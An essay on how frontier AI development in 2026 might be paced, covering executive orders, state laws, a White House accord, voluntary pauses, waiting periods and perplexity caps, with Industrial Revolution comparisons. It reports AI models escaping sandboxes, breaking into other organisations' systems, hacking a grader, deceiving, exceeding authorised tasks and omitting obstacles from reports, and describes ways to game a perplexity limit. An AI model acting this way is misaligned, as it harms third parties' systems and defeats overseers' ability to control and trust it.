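In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to the best AI models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, and that the models returned on July 1. At the government's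 request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. An analysis by the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department's order was fast and did what it was meant to do. A similar order could hardly have worked on a spinning machine that hundreds of mills already owned. But the order applied to models that Anthropic had already trained. Like the Factory Acts, it set no limit on how quickly new technology could be developed.

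The government would also share the details of its new framework's rules only with companies that might take part, Forlini reported in August, and in November it was still refusing to publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. When there are only a few companies, officials can settle matters in private meetings, but then outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

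### State laws for the largest developers

State legislatures have written laws with a handful of companies in mind. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. Illinois passed a similar law in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

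A revenue threshold spares small companies and university groups while still covering the leaders. It would have been of little use in Britain, where many important inventors ran small businesses. But New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws mainly give the public and regulators more information, and none of them limits the speed of development.

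### The White House accord

On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first five have more compute than any other American developers, so six signatures were enough to cover most frontier AI development in the United States.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord recommends:

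1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

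The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The vice president also preferred working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies had already adopted several of the accord's recommended practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. These practices sometimes failed. In July, OpenAI's models had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep them off the web and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

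The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The accord could make some accidents less likely if the auditors are competent and independent, but it does nothing to slow development.

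### Developers that held themselves back

The Hugging Face breach also led to a voluntary pause. OpenAI's models had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

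In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. OpenAI said this model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI's decision kept a flawed model away from customers, who got a newer one within about two months.

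Anthropic made a larger commitment. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. No particular incident prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

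Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing methods on small models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. They lose six weeks of help from the new model. If, for example, that model would make research 6% faster than the current best model does, going without it for 42 days would lose them about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06). If a later model made research 50% faster, they would lose 21 days. Such a pause would therefore matter more once AI does more of the research.

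Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because customers may wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, a real commercial sacrifice, even if the company's research falls only a few days behind. The delay could also be worth more than 2 or 3 days if it keeps a spy from stealing the model.

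Some readers doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. People outside the company can't easily settle this, which is a weakness of any voluntary delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

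A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes sense only if it might persuade the others to stop. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone would need a better than 57% chance of bringing one about to be worthwhile. One company's example is unlikely to be that persuasive, but the answer depends on the first two numbers, and a company can easily overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

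### Limits for every developer

Gan's model suggests that a common rule would reduce risk much more than one developer's restraint, but companies can't easily agree on such a rule among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began this round of proposals, Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, and could set this up quickly.

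In his November essay, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can understand them. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long such waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI). Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier stages. Both estimates used the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent checks on each other.

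| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | n/a | n/a | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | n/a |

A 14-day wait does more than Anthropic's six-week delay because it applies to every new model throughout takeoff. The overall delay is much shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers carry on with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. A company that waited 60 days for each of eight generations of models would wait 480 days in total, but the estimated delay is about four months. Amodei wants to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities.

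OpenAI has proposed a different kind of common limit. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggests that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity, among other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 has a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average it is about as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Under a limit of 2.1, no company could train a model that predicted the test text any better.

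Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed OpenAI's far more capable o3, which supports his first point. His third point is worrying too, because reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hack their grader.

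*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could train a capable model never to output the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to every Z in the test, making its perplexity infinite. Auditors would catch this at once. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed how its model divides text into tokens, or trained the model on something other than predicting the next token, because the company might have good reasons to do either.

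Larsen and colleagues worry more that unused improvements would build up, because researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. If one company then broke the agreement, or everyone agreed to relax it, progress could catch up very quickly, much as OpenAI's pretraining seems to have done in 2026. A cap on research compute has the same problem, because a company can switch its chips back to research.

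They still support the proposal. A third party could test every company's models on the same text, negotiators could add other limits later, and a temporary slowdown would provide some time. Kaplan has published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so the companies disagree more about the measure than about the need for one. The companies can have this argument because there are so few of them. Thousands of steam engineers could hardly have negotiated a limit on engine efficiency, even with a good measure of it.

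### Who writes the rules?

The strongest argument against relying on this small group is that its members may end up writing the rules. If a favourable rule is worth $10 billion to an industry of five equal companies, each gains $2 billion and has a strong reason to lobby for it. If the same industry had ten thousand equal companies, each would gain $1 million, and most would leave the lobbying to others.

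Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar charge against Anthropic, arguing that Amodei's September plan would give the company an advantage by requiring others to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders have good intentions.

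Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR staff who would work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because governments impose them and can levy heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would have good reason to apply for one, and would be unlikely to write a harsh report beforehand. If the developer paid evaluators as much as its own staff, they would depend on it even more directly. Karpf cites the precedent of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

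Amodei's November essay answers part of this. It calls for laws requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It also opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, or that would protect companies from lawsuits over their carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that wanted only weak rules would not take these positions. But the evaluators' pay and career prospects remain a problem, and so does the government's dependence on companies for technical expertise.

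A dispersed industry can also capture its regulators, as the mill-owning magistrates showed. Parliament made progress by sending in outside inspectors paid from public funds, which is roughly what Karpf thinks AI needs.

### Power in private hands

Private restraint also gives a few executives wide discretion. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough. Either company could have decided otherwise. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

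Amodei argues that a responsible leading company can improve the rest of the industry. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because he considers Anthropic's standards still far too low and believes rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

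Giving the decision to a government takes it out of private hands but does not spread it more widely. A government that can withdraw two models within days could use the same power against a company it dislikes, and by September Amodei had become a favourite target of Trump's supporters. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both releases and training, under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He still thinks a government with many flaws is a better judge than a company weighing the risks and benefits of its own products.

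Everyone in the British workshops had much less power of this kind. Boulton and Watt could block other engineers' use of the condenser until 1800, but they had no say over looms or blast furnaces. Dispersed invention prevented any one person from choosing the direction of industry, but it didn't give the people most affected a choice. Workers had little power, and the children in the mills had to wait decades for Parliament to act.

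### Developers in other countries

The Preston magistrates' worry of 1779 now applies to China. An American law can't bind Chinese developers, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are three to seven months behind. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a slowdown of "an extra year or two" in the United States alone could erase that lead.

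Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, mainly by keeping export controls on chips, while seeking cooperation on safety. The White House has already agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz adds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

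Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years rather than one or two, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have American companies pause research as soon as possible to show that they were serious. They would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Anthropic has suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down. Inspectors would find experiments inside a data centre harder to count than missiles.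 But very large data centres are difficult to hide, and inspectors would have only a few countries and companies to check, whereas they could not have checked every workshop in Britain and France during the Industrial Revolution.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

Each mistake is more serious when there are few developers. Suppose every developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a product with a dangerous flaw in a given year. With 10,000 workshops of equal size, about 1,000 would do so each year, and the flaws would reach about 10% of customers. With five developers of equal size, the average is also 10%, but in any given year there is a 59% chance that no customer gets a flawed product and a 41% chance that at least a fifth of them do.

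Real developers also make similar mistakes. By the end of September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had got out of their test environments. In four cases, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

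Concentration also makes mistakes quicker to correct, because a company can replace a faulty model for all its customers in a day. Three or four companies can warn one another about a new problem within hours. Neither advantage applies to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

A rule that applies to every developer can also be mistaken. If governments limited perplexity and every developer responded by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, nobody would still be using the older approach to show whether it had been safer. Parliament avoided this problem with the mills by regulating one industry first and extending the rules to others over several decades, but AI regulators may not have that much time.
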